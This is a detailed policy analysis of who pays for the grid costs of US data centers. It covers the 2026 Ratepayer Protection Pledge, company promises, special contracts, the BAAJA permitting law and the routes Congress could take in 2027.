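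Congress could combine the PURPA standard with Landsman's federal pricing. It could give each commission two years to adopt a rule at least as protective as the federal standard, and have FERC set the price data centers pay in any state that had not done so by then. The Supreme Court approved this kind of choice in *New York v. United States*, because a state that declines leaves the regulation to a federal agency. Oregon and Ohio could keep tariffs that met the standard.

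## What technology companies and utilities promise and oppose

The largest technology companies have already promised to do much of what these bills would require. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4, eight days after Trump announced it in his State of the Union address (EPA, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency hosted the pledge's expansion in July. Members of both parties want to make the promises legally binding. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House energy committee, said in June that he wanted to write the pledge into law (Quiñones, *Guthrie doubles down on data center energy legislation*, 2026). Heinrich's GRID Savings Act would make the pledge's promise on grid equipment binding for the largest customers.

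### What the companies signed

In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), technology companies make three promises that directly concern household bills. They agree to pay the full cost of new power supply for their data centers, to pay for the grid upgrades those sites require, and to keep paying for what utilities build for them "whether they use the electricity or not." They also promise to hire locally and, "whenever possible," to offer their backup generators to the grid during shortages.

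The pledge is much vaguer than the bills and tariffs that deal with the same costs.

| Promise | What the pledge leaves open | A more specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for new power supply | When the supply must be ready, and which plants count as "additive" | Schiff's bill requires power that can reach the data center and match its needs over time |
| Pay for grid upgrades | How much of a shared upgrade is an "adequate" payment | Landsman's bill covers the full cost of lines tied to data centers' growing demand |
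| Pay for unused power and equipment | What share, for how long, and with what collateral | AEP Ohio charges for up to 85 percent of reserved power for up to 12 years, and usually requires collateral for half the total |

The pledge has the same timing gap as Schiff's bill. A company could open the 300 MW data center from the earlier market example years before its new power plant without clearly breaking its promise. Until the plant opened, each household would pay $3.60 more a month.

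Trump's proclamation on the pledge, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), goes further than the text the companies accepted. It describes the companies as guaranteeing that data centers' energy needs "will not increase household electricity costs." Taken literally, that guarantee would also cover higher market prices. But the proclamation names nobody to check the guarantee and sets no penalty for breaking it.

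Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* found no provision in the pledge for independent audits and no method for deciding whether a company had paid enough. CEPR, a progressive think tank, called the pledge "a pinky swear with no enforcement mechanisms." Trump suggested at the signing that faster permits would give companies a reason to comply, according to Power Magazine, but the pledge does not make permits conditional on compliance.

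In July, the administration expanded the pledge to utilities, developers and state officials. About 200 more utilities and developers were to join, according to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers*. EPA says the pledge now covers 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure measures how much of the country the signers serve, not what share of their costs data centers pay.

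Twenty-three governors, all Republicans, signed an addendum to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), promising to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions." Democrats have since won five of those governorships, in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. The new governors are not bound by their predecessors' signatures and may well want stricter rules. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor tracked by Data Center Watch, a project of a security consultancy, 32 support stronger regulation or restrictions, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

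### What individual companies have added

Some companies have made more detailed promises of their own. Google says it will pay all the power and infrastructure costs directly driven by its growth, through long contracts with minimum payments and collateral, according to Power Magazine. Ohio adopted the same kinds of terms. Amazon says it has accepted similar terms in five states. Microsoft supports a proposed Wisconsin tariff that would charge very large customers the full cost of serving them. Microsoft has also contracted for 7,900 MW of new supply in the Midwest's main grid region, more than double what it uses there.

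Technology companies generally agree to pay, but the amount is still in dispute. In the Ohio case, they accepted minimum charges but wanted lower charges in the early years and lower exit costs.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, did not sign the pledge but made a broader promise in February. It said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and, until new supply came online, cover the increase in power prices caused by their demand. That addresses the timing gap, but Anthropic would first have to decide how to calculate its share of an increase that several data centers cause together.

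Anthropic and OpenAI rent some of the data centers they use, which complicates their promises. Anthropic said it was still working out how to address the effects of leased sites. OpenAI's latest promise covers future campuses it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). But SB Energy will build, own and operate a planned Ohio campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The first 800 MW, due in 2028, will mainly use AEP's existing infrastructure, and later phases will need new power plants and transmission lines.

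As worded, the latest promise would not cover the Ohio campus. OpenAI had promised in January to pay for the energy infrastructure its Stargate data centers need, though many details were unclear at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026). If AEP Ohio serves the campus, the utility's data-center tariff may protect households more reliably than either promise, because the tariff binds whoever signs the power contract.

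A company can also honor the promise to supply its own power by staying off the grid. According to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026), Amazon is developing a 7,600 MW gas-powered data center in West Texas, and Microsoft is working with Chevron on one of about 2,000 MW nearby. CAP objects to such sites mainly because they contribute nothing to the shared grid.

### Two tests of Google's promise

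Indiana regulators approved a plan in October for the utility AES Indiana to power a Google data center in Monrovia. The companies and regulators say Google will pay the full $737 million cost, but a consumer group fears that other customers could owe $74 million for transmission upgrades (Cassel, 2026, *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia*). If the hypothetical utility from the earlier examples spread $74 million over its other customers, each household would pay about 89 cents a month in the first year.

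The dispute is over the part of the cost that is hardest to trace. An expert cited in *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026) said that local projects are fairly easy to connect to one data center, but that it is harder to determine who benefits from regional upgrades. Google and the consumer group could therefore agree that Google should pay its own costs and still disagree about the $74 million.

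The other test is in Arkansas, where Google has a contract with the utility Entergy. Google will pay $526 million toward a $1.6 billion solar and battery project and $190 million for transmission upgrades, according to records described in *Google Pays Only a Third of Its Solar Plant* (Raman, 2026). Raman concludes that other customers will cover the rest of the plant. Entergy disputes this and says Google's minimum payments could bring the value of the 20-year contract to $2.103 billion, according to *Google's $2.1 Billion Arkansas Power Contract* (Raman, 2026).

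The known figures do not show whether Google will cover the plant's full cost. Its $526 million up-front payment leaves about $1.07 billion. Under the equipment assumptions in the earlier examples, owning that share would cost about $2.2 billion over 20 years, close to the value Entergy gives for the whole contract. But if that value includes the up-front payment, or if Google's payments also have to cover its other electricity and grid costs, other customers may have to pay for part of the plant, though they may also get some of its output. Google says the deal covers its full energy costs and will save Arkansas customers more than $1 billion, according to Power Magazine. The public cannot check that claim because important terms, including the price, remain confidential.

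#### Special contracts

The Arkansas agreement is a special contract, meaning a utility and one customer negotiated it privately instead of using a public tariff. State commissions usually have to approve such contracts, but they often let the parties keep the terms secret.

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative made the main case against these contracts in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), based on nearly 50 regulatory proceedings. They argue that a utility has a reason to offer a low price to attract a data center, and can try to recover the difference from households, which have no other supplier of grid service. Confidentiality makes this harder for outsiders to notice. Martin and Peskoe recommend putting new data centers on public tariffs and reviewing special contracts much more strictly.

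A special contract can also benefit households. Amazon's agreement with Northern Indiana Public Service Company should save customers about $1 billion over 15 years, according to a projection cited by Power Magazine. Divided among 500,000 households, that would be about $11 a month each. A contract can also suit a project that a standard tariff handles poorly, and companies have a legitimate reason to hide their plans from competitors.

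But keeping contracts secret undermines the argument that companies' promises are enough. If a promise can be enforced only through the contract, someone who represents households has to be able to read it. A commission could let the state's ratepayer advocate review the full terms in confidence and publish a yearly comparison of what the data center paid and what it cost to serve, which need not include the price per megawatt-hour.

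### What each group stands to gain

Investor-owned utilities want data centers as customers and want to own the equipment that serves them. They earn a return only on equipment they finance, so a utility can sincerely support making data centers pay for that equipment while opposing having them pay up front.

The industry's statements in July fit that interest. Drew Maloney, chief executive of the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), which represents investor-owned utilities, said that connecting large loads responsibly "creates win-wins in our communities," according to the White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026). PPL, whose utilities include one in Pennsylvania, pointed to its separate rate classes and enforceable tariffs. Such tariffs protect a utility from a customer that leaves early and usually let the utility keep its return.

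Pomerantz expects investor-owned utilities to fight reforms at least as hard as data-center developers do. He wants governments to give data centers faster connections if the centers pay for and use power in ways that benefit all customers. Data centers that use less power at peak hours could need fewer new plants and lines, which would leave utilities with less to invest in.

City-owned utilities and cooperatives have no shareholders, so they have less reason to build more than they need. But many are small, and one failed data center could leave their customers with a large debt. Scott Corwin of the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, said in July that other customers "should not bear the brunt" of serving data centers. The association signed the pledge, but a federal mandate could take pricing decisions away from these utilities' local boards.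 Landsman's bill would exempt most of them.

Independent power producers, which sell electricity in wholesale markets, gain when demand exceeds supply. A company that sold 1,000 MW in PJM's latest capacity auction would have earned about $84 million more a year without the price cap, based on PJM's estimate of the uncapped price. Such a company has good reason to oppose a lower cap or a large publicly arranged purchase of new supply, unless it expects to win the new contracts. Rules that make data centers bring their own power give producers new customers on long contracts, but could also reduce the high prices that existing plants earn.

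Data-center developers care most about speed and predictable terms. They can accept a high charge more easily than an uncertain one. A developer can budget for a known charge of $24 million a year, but it may not be able to get a loan while it waits for a disputed cost study. A clear federal rule could therefore help developers even if it raised their costs.

### What they have said since the election

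OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* appeared on November 5, two days after the election and the same day Schumer described his priorities. OpenAI promised "financial assurances" to protect other customers if it canceled or delayed a project, and said its data centers would use less power when demand was high. It also called on lawmakers to require developers to cover their electricity costs and to reward companies that use less power at peak times, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. OpenAI, one of the pledge's original signers, therefore supports a mandate, at least in principle. Because it has already promised to pay, it also has an interest in making its competitors do the same.

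The same day, Google promised to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades for a $17 billion data center it plans in Wyoming.

The Data Center Coalition has been more guarded. Its representative Dan Diorio acknowledged that many winning candidates had promised moratoriums on construction and warned of "real world consequences" if they delivered, including lost tax revenue for host communities, according to ABC News. His warning was about moratoriums, not about charging data centers for their costs. In late November, the group held that its members pay their own way for power but that lawmakers should not single them out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026).

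Before the election, utility executives had been promoting their lists of planned data centers on earnings calls. Afterward, they talked more about other sources of growth, their concern for affordability and their good relations with incoming officials, according to *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026). EEI does not appear to have responded publicly to the Democrats' plan by early December.

Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute told Edwards that Democratic bills and campaign statements suggest voluntary standards "will not be enough for many congressional Democrats."

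### The case against mandates

#### Data centers already pay their costs

The Clean Energy Buyers Association, whose members include large corporate electricity customers, praises the March pledge in *A Pledge for Power* and says technology companies have been contributing to grid costs for years. The E3 study of Amazon sites supports this for some places. But Cornell researchers estimate that data-center operators pay only about 38 percent of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth, according to *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino 2026).

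Both kinds of result are possible because the answer depends on which payments are counted. In the earlier 300 MW example with average pricing, the data center's share of the new equipment is $2.2 million a year, or 9 percent of the $24 million cost. Its total transmission payments are $13.1 million, equal to 55 percent of that cost. Someone who wants to show that data centers pay too little can cite the 9 percent figure, and a data-center company can cite the 55 percent figure. NPR's *AI data centers* (Neuman, 2026) likewise reports that it is difficult to determine how much households pay and how much they gain.

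A binding rule should cost little to a company that already pays its full costs, and would mostly affect companies that don't. The industry can fairly object that a badly written rule might charge a data center for equipment it did not need, or delay projects while regulators argue over the amount. Those are good reasons to write the rule carefully, but they are not evidence that voluntary promises will protect households.

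#### Data centers spread fixed costs

Several of the studies described earlier found that a large customer can lower household bills by sharing the cost of the existing grid. Arushi Sharma Frank and Jigar Shah, a former Energy Department official, accept this theory but warn in *The Utility Math Monster Eating America's Cookies* (Frank and Shah, 2026) that the way utilities make money can use up the savings.

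In the first section's example, a 600 MW data center that needs $100 million of equipment saves each household $1 a month. If the utility then invests another $100 million in something else, its yearly costs rise by $12 million, and households pay half of that, or $1 a month each. This cancels their savings, while the utility can earn a return on $200 million of new investment instead of $100 million.

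Some of that investment might be useful, and the same spending would have raised bills without the data center. But a projected saving does not guarantee a lower bill. A commission could require the utility to return the data center's contribution to households as a separate credit, so that the utility would have to justify new spending separately.

#### The rules single out one industry

The industry's best argument on fairness is that every large customer should face the same rule. The Center for Data Innovation made this argument against the Ratepayer Protection Act.

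The cost-based reply is that data centers' rapid growth has created a different problem. PJM's market monitor attributes 46 percent of the cost of four recent capacity auctions to them, and no other industry had developers asking AEP Ohio for over 30,000 MW. Regulators have long charged groups of customers differently when the cost of serving them differs. That justifies special terms for risks that data centers pose, such as inflated requests for power, but not letting another customer of the same size avoid paying for the same substation.

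Congress could answer most of this objection by setting a size threshold for all industries, as Heinrich's bill does. But the steel industry backed the Ratepayer Protection Act only because it covers data centers alone, so a threshold for all industries might win over one opponent but lose the steel industry's support.

#### Investment may move elsewhere

Developers can choose among many states, so a state with strict terms may lose projects, as Ohio may have. Building-trades unions worry about losing jobs, and Gioino points out that projects blocked by a moratorium may move to more welcoming communities.

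A national rule would leave developers less to gain by moving to another state, which is a good argument for one. Under some of the bills, they could still avoid the rule by moving to Texas or to an exempt utility's territory. Moving abroad would avoid all of the bills, but grid costs alone are probably too small to justify that. The full cost of the Indiana power project, $737 million, would equal about 4 percent of what Google plans to spend on its Wyoming data center, though comparing different sites gives only a rough sense of scale.

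Smaller developers with less cash would find the costs harder to cover, and some projects would probably not go ahead. Households in regions with spare power would have more reason to regret losing those projects than households in PJM, where supply is short.

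## Getting a bill past the Senate and the president

From January, Democrats can pass a data-center bill in the House without Republican votes. They will need some Republicans to get it through the Senate, and Trump can veto it. Many Republicans have supported modest rules on who pays for the grid, but few have supported limits on construction.

### The votes needed in 2027

Democrats need at least 218 of 435 seats to control the House. They need at least 51 of 100 to control the Senate, counting independents who side with them, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans. The table uses those minimums, so its last column shows the most Republican votes Democrats could need if every Democrat voted yes.

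| Step | Votes needed at full attendance | Smallest Democratic majority | Republicans needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 218 | 72 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 51 | 16 |

Each additional Democratic seat lowers these numbers by one, and each Democrat who votes no raises them by one. After debate ends, the Senate can pass a bill by a simple majority.

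Overriding a veto would take the votes of about a third of the Republicans in each chamber, which is unlikely. Even BAAJA, which Schumer and most Republicans supported, fell short of two-thirds of the members voting by two votes in the Senate and 35 in the House. In practice, Democrats need a bill that Trump will sign.

Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, would let Democrats avoid the 60-vote requirement. A reconciliation bill could include a tax on data centers' electricity use, such as the one CAP proposes. It probably could not include a rule on who pays for a substation, because Senate rules exclude provisions that affect the federal budget only incidentally. Trump could still veto the bill.

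### Who will control the agenda

Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader, is in line to become speaker and would decide which bills reach the House floor. Schumer would do much the same in the Senate. Two committee chairs would do most of the drafting on electricity.

In the House, that would probably be Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee and its former chair. Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, reported in July that Pallone would first pursue "federal guardrails" made up of pollution rules, standards for where data centers can go, and ratepayer protections. Pallone said a national moratorium on construction was a real possibility if Congress could not agree on them.

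Pallone had already started preparing. Over four months, his staff met with companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Anthropic to ask about their projects' energy use, environmental effects and dealings with local communities.

Heinrich, who is in line to chair the Senate energy committee, said before the election that his cost bill would be a top priority. The bill deals only with transmission, where BAAJA now has binding rules. If he reintroduces it unchanged, it will mostly add to those rules and leave out the costs that BAAJA handles least firmly.

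Neither committee appears to have announced a 2027 agenda by early December. This account of the chairs' plans therefore relies on statements made before the election and before BAAJA became law.

### The dispute over a moratorium

Pallone surprised other Democrats on June 24 by endorsing a national pause on data-center construction. Siegel (2026), in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, described him as one of the highest-ranking lawmakers to support the idea. Pallone called the Ratepayer Protection Act and other bills then before his committee "not nearly enough," according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. He told Siegel in July that about half a dozen towns in his district had recently imposed moratoriums or rejected major projects.

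Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York have gone further by writing moratorium legislation. E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* reports that Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group that worked closely with them on the legislation, said the Ratepayer Protection Act fell short of the comprehensive framework communities need.

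Other senior Democrats did not endorse a moratorium. Kathy Castor of Florida, who cosponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, said she understood Pallone's position but did not think Congress could "just stop everything now." Jeffries said a moratorium was not a position he had articulated "at this moment." Schumer told union leaders on July 14 that Senate Democrats wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had not said, "Don't build data centers."

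A data center moratorium had few supporters in Congress at the start of July, as the title of Siegel and Portuondo (2026), *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, indicates. It gained support after the election, and on November 17 a group of leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Jeffries and Schumer may also have changed their positions since their remarks in the summer, but the members publicly calling for a moratorium are still far short of a House majority.

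A pause could keep some costs off household bills. PJM's market monitor attributes most of data centers' effect on recent capacity auctions to facilities not yet built, so removing them from the forecast could eventually lower the price. But utilities have already built equipment for some of those facilities. In the first section's example, $100 million of equipment costs each household $1.20 a month if the data center never opens. A moratorium bill would need to specify whether projects under construction could finish and, if not, who would pay for the lines that serve them.

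The moratorium is a weak threat in Congress. Even if united, Democrats would need votes from up to nine Republican senators, and then Trump's signature. After the election, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, remained firmly opposed to a pause, according to Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*.

Local and state action gives Pallone more leverage. In July, New York became the first state to pause new data-center permits. *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026) reports that on November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A company that faces a different ban in every county might accept strict federal cost rules if those rules made local governments more willing to approve projects. But none of the cost bills would stop a town from rejecting a data center, so companies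 may doubt that they would get much in return.

### Republicans who favor action

Republicans who want Congress to act disagree about how far it should go. Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act would keep new data centers off the grid. Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) describes it as one of the first bipartisan bills on the subject. Guthrie, Evans and Husted backed the much less restrictive Ratepayer Protection Act.

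In March, Senators Rick Scott of Florida and Roger Marshall of Kansas submitted a concurrent resolution about the pledge and affordable electricity (Senate record reproduced by congress.wiki, 2026). Such a resolution does not go to the president and would not require a data center to pay for anything.

These positions suggest that a bill leaving most decisions to state commissions could win nine Republican votes. They are much weaker evidence of support for Landsman's bill, which would have FERC set data centers' retail prices. Hawley is the only Republican senator among these sponsors who has backed a ban on connecting new data centers to the grid.

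### The November permitting bill

BAAJA is the only one of these measures to become law. Republican Senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee negotiated it with Democratic Senators Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). The Senate voted 73-25 to advance the bill on November 9 (Henderson, 2026, *Senate Advances Permitting Reform Bill In 73 To 25 Vote*) and passed it 62-33 ten days later.

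Opponents called the law a deal for data centers. One campaign named itself No Dirty Data Center Deal and listed every representative's position in its *BAAJA House Tracker*. The law does help companies that want to build data centers, because it speeds up permits for power lines and gas pipelines, but it also makes those companies pay more for transmission.

#### What the cost provision requires

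Section 2107 contains the main rules on data-center costs. Kircher and Cha, two university researchers who opposed the bill, analyzed the section a week before the Senate passed the bill. They found that it gives FERC clear procedures and deadlines only for transmission costs. For other costs, they say, it mostly lists voluntary steps for states. ABC News reported that the Senate approved the bill without amendments from rank-and-file members, so the researchers' analysis probably still applies.

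Transmission makes up about 15 percent of a retail electricity bill, according to the figure Kircher and Cha use, or $22.50 of a $150 monthly bill. The other $127.50 includes the costs of power plants and local lines, and protecting households from those costs depends on the state commission. Data centers cause only part of either amount, so these figures show how much of the bill the mandatory rule covers, not how much a household will save.

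Goggin and colleagues, who view the law much more favorably, likewise describe its "Ratepayer Protection Floor" as a set of further policies that states could adopt. The name is misleading if states can decline, because households in a state that adopted none of the policies would have no guaranteed minimum protection.

Kolus and colleagues projected savings by modeling a full prohibition on cost shifting. If some states don't take the voluntary steps, the savings from data-center payments will be smaller than projected. However, the researchers left out parts of the bill that they expect to lower prices further.

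The climate group Evergreen Action, which supports the bill, says in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) that it would keep families from paying if a data center closes or never opens, and would give local governments technical help in judging proposals. The technical help is new. The protection against failed projects depends on the contract terms that states adopt, except for transmission costs that FERC can assign.

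The two sides also disagree about whether the law will push data centers off the grid. Kircher and Cha argue that higher grid charges could lead developers to burn gas on site instead. Evergreen Action expects the opposite, because faster permits for power lines would make it easier to connect to the grid. It reports that developers have proposed about 90,000 MW of on-site gas plants. It also reports that a transmission line can take 17 years to permit, compared with under three for a pipeline.

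Both effects are plausible, but they would arrive at different times. FERC can change a transmission charge within a few years, while a line that gets its permit in 2028 still has to be built. The law may therefore encourage some developers to leave the grid at first, but it may make the grid more attractive later.

#### How Democrats split

Schumer supported the bill, but about two-thirds of the Democratic senators who voted opposed it. In the House, 46 Democrats voted yes and 165 voted no, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. The other 203 yes votes were ten short of a majority of those voting, so Republicans needed Democratic support even though they controlled the chamber.

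Jeffries and the other House Democratic leaders voted no. Their statement, as quoted by CBS News, focused on environmental review, tribal sovereignty, access to the courts and the lack of any guarantee that the administration would approve low-carbon projects. None of those objections was about making data centers pay, so the cost provision could probably win many of the 165 if it came up by itself.

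Oregon's two senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, delayed the final Senate vote while they sought amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands. They were among several Democrats who wanted to wait for the new Congress, when their party would be in a stronger position. Speaker Mike Johnson hoped to pass the bill before Democrats took over, according to *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House* (Henderson, 2026).

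#### A possible exemption

*House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), a draft letter to House leaders from December, alleges that the Senate passed a separate bill, S. 5854, without debate or a recorded vote, and that the bill would exempt some data centers from BAAJA's ratepayer protections. No news report or official record appears to confirm this, so the allegation needs checking. If it is accurate, the bill would lapse unless the House passed it by early January.

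### The Trump administration's record

Trump has repeatedly said that data centers should pay for their own power, and his administration has done more to bring that about than Democrats usually acknowledge. However, most of its measures are voluntary or depend on others to act.

| Date | Action | What it requires of data centers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The energy secretary directs FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large loads | Nothing until FERC acts |
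| March 2026 | Seven technology companies sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Nothing enforceable |
| July 2026 | The administration expands the pledge to utilities, developers and governors | Nothing enforceable |
| October 2026 | The Energy Department presses PJM at FERC to track projects and assign costs | Nothing until PJM or FERC acts |
| December 2026 | Trump signs BAAJA | Higher transmission charges, once FERC and utilities carry out the law |

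In June, FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules for data centers but did not go as far as the administration had asked, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. The October filing about PJM, which Howland called rare, at least shows that the Energy Department was willing to argue for better protection in a formal case, where regulators have to weigh its views.

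Higgins and colleagues estimate that other policies raise electricity bills, including the 2025 repeal of clean-energy tax credits and the Energy Department's emergency orders to keep old plants open. These measures affect how much power is available and what it costs, regardless of who pays for the grid.

Trump promoted BAAJA mainly as a way to build more. At the signing, he promised construction "at record levels at record pace," according to Portuondo. Judging by that record, he might accept a rule in 2027 that makes data centers pay and lets them build. He would almost certainly veto a moratorium, and probably a permit system that let the Energy Department refuse new sites.

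### The routes open in 2027

#### A stand-alone bill

A bill about data-center costs alone would be the easiest for voters to understand, and the House could pass it early in the year. The obvious starting point is the Ratepayer Protection Act, which 417 House members supported before Senate Democrats blocked it in September. Democrats could add stronger collateral requirements and a FERC rule for states that fail to act.

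Democrats would most likely have to give up the FERC rule. Many Republicans could support the September bill because it left the decision to state commissions, and a federal backup would take that decision away from some commissions. Without the rule, households in a state that did nothing would keep paying the $5.63 a month from the previous example of a 200 MW data center, minus whatever BAAJA removes.

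Republicans might also ask for a concession to the industry, such as a limit on state moratoriums or on utility tariffs stricter than the federal standard. Such a limit could leave households in Ohio or Oregon with less protection than they have now. It would also divide Republicans, since Representative Tom Barrett's bill would defend state and local decisions about data centers.

A mild bill has a good chance of becoming law. Democrats have to decide whether to accept one, after calling a similar bill toothless, or to pass a strong version in the House and let Senate Republicans block it before the 2028 election.

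#### A bargain joined to permitting reform

BAAJA was this kind of bargain. Republicans got faster approval of pipelines and other projects, and Democrats got new charges on data centers and help for power lines. Democrats agreed to it in December, so they cannot offer the same concessions again.

House Republicans want grid operators to be able to move plants that can run on demand ahead of others waiting to connect. In a second bargain, Democrats could offer a new trade, accepting that change in return for a binding rule that data centers pay for the power plants they make necessary. Those plants are the largest cost that BAAJA leaves mostly to the states. In the 200 MW example, such a rule could keep $4.50 a month off each household's bill.

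That trade would probably make solar and battery projects wait longer to connect. Many House Democrats would object, and a speaker who voted against BAAJA might not want to bring a similar compromise to the floor. The trade would also be hard to negotiate while the parties argue over whether the administration is carrying out the first deal fairly. Whitehouse supported BAAJA to get more renewable energy built, which Trump has shown little interest in.

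#### An addition to a bill that must pass

Congress passes a defense policy bill nearly every year and has to pass spending bills to keep the government open. Adding a data-center provision to one of these bills would make the provision politically riskier to vote against, though the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump would have to accept or veto the whole bill, because a president cannot strike out single provisions.

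Leaders usually keep additions to a larger bill small, since any serious objection can hold up the rest of it. A provision that sets up a FERC conference on protecting households, as in Landsman's H.R. 6529, could fit. So could the part of Heinrich's bill that would tell state commissions what each large customer's equipment costs and who pays for it. Neither would directly lower electricity bills, but both would help regulators who want to act.

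A spending bill could also bar an agency from using its money for a particular purpose, such as leasing public land to data centers. Democrats who accepted such a limit would get a weaker rule than the one they proposed, and it would normally expire with the funding after a year. A utility recovers the cost of a power line over 40 years, so a one-year rule gives households little protection.

#### Hearings that build pressure

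Hearings don't require Republican votes or the president's signature, so Pallone and Heinrich could begin them in the first weeks of the new Congress. Committees can also subpoena documents, which would let members see agreements that utilities and technology companies now keep secret. Google's contract with Entergy in Arkansas would be a good one to subpoena, because its full terms would show whether Google covers its costs.

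FERC commissioners would also be useful witnesses. FERC has to turn BAAJA's transmission provision into charges, and the details will determine how much data centers pay. Heinrich helped negotiate the law, so he could question the commissioners about what Congress intended. Careful oversight might save households more in 2027 than a new bill that fails in the Senate.

The main drawback of relying on hearings is delay. If a 2027 law covered only new customers, as the Ratepayer Protection Act would have, it would not apply to any contract signed while committees gathered evidence. In the earlier example of a 300 MW data center under average pricing, each household would keep paying $1.09 more a month in transmission charges unless BAAJA or the state commission changed the rate.
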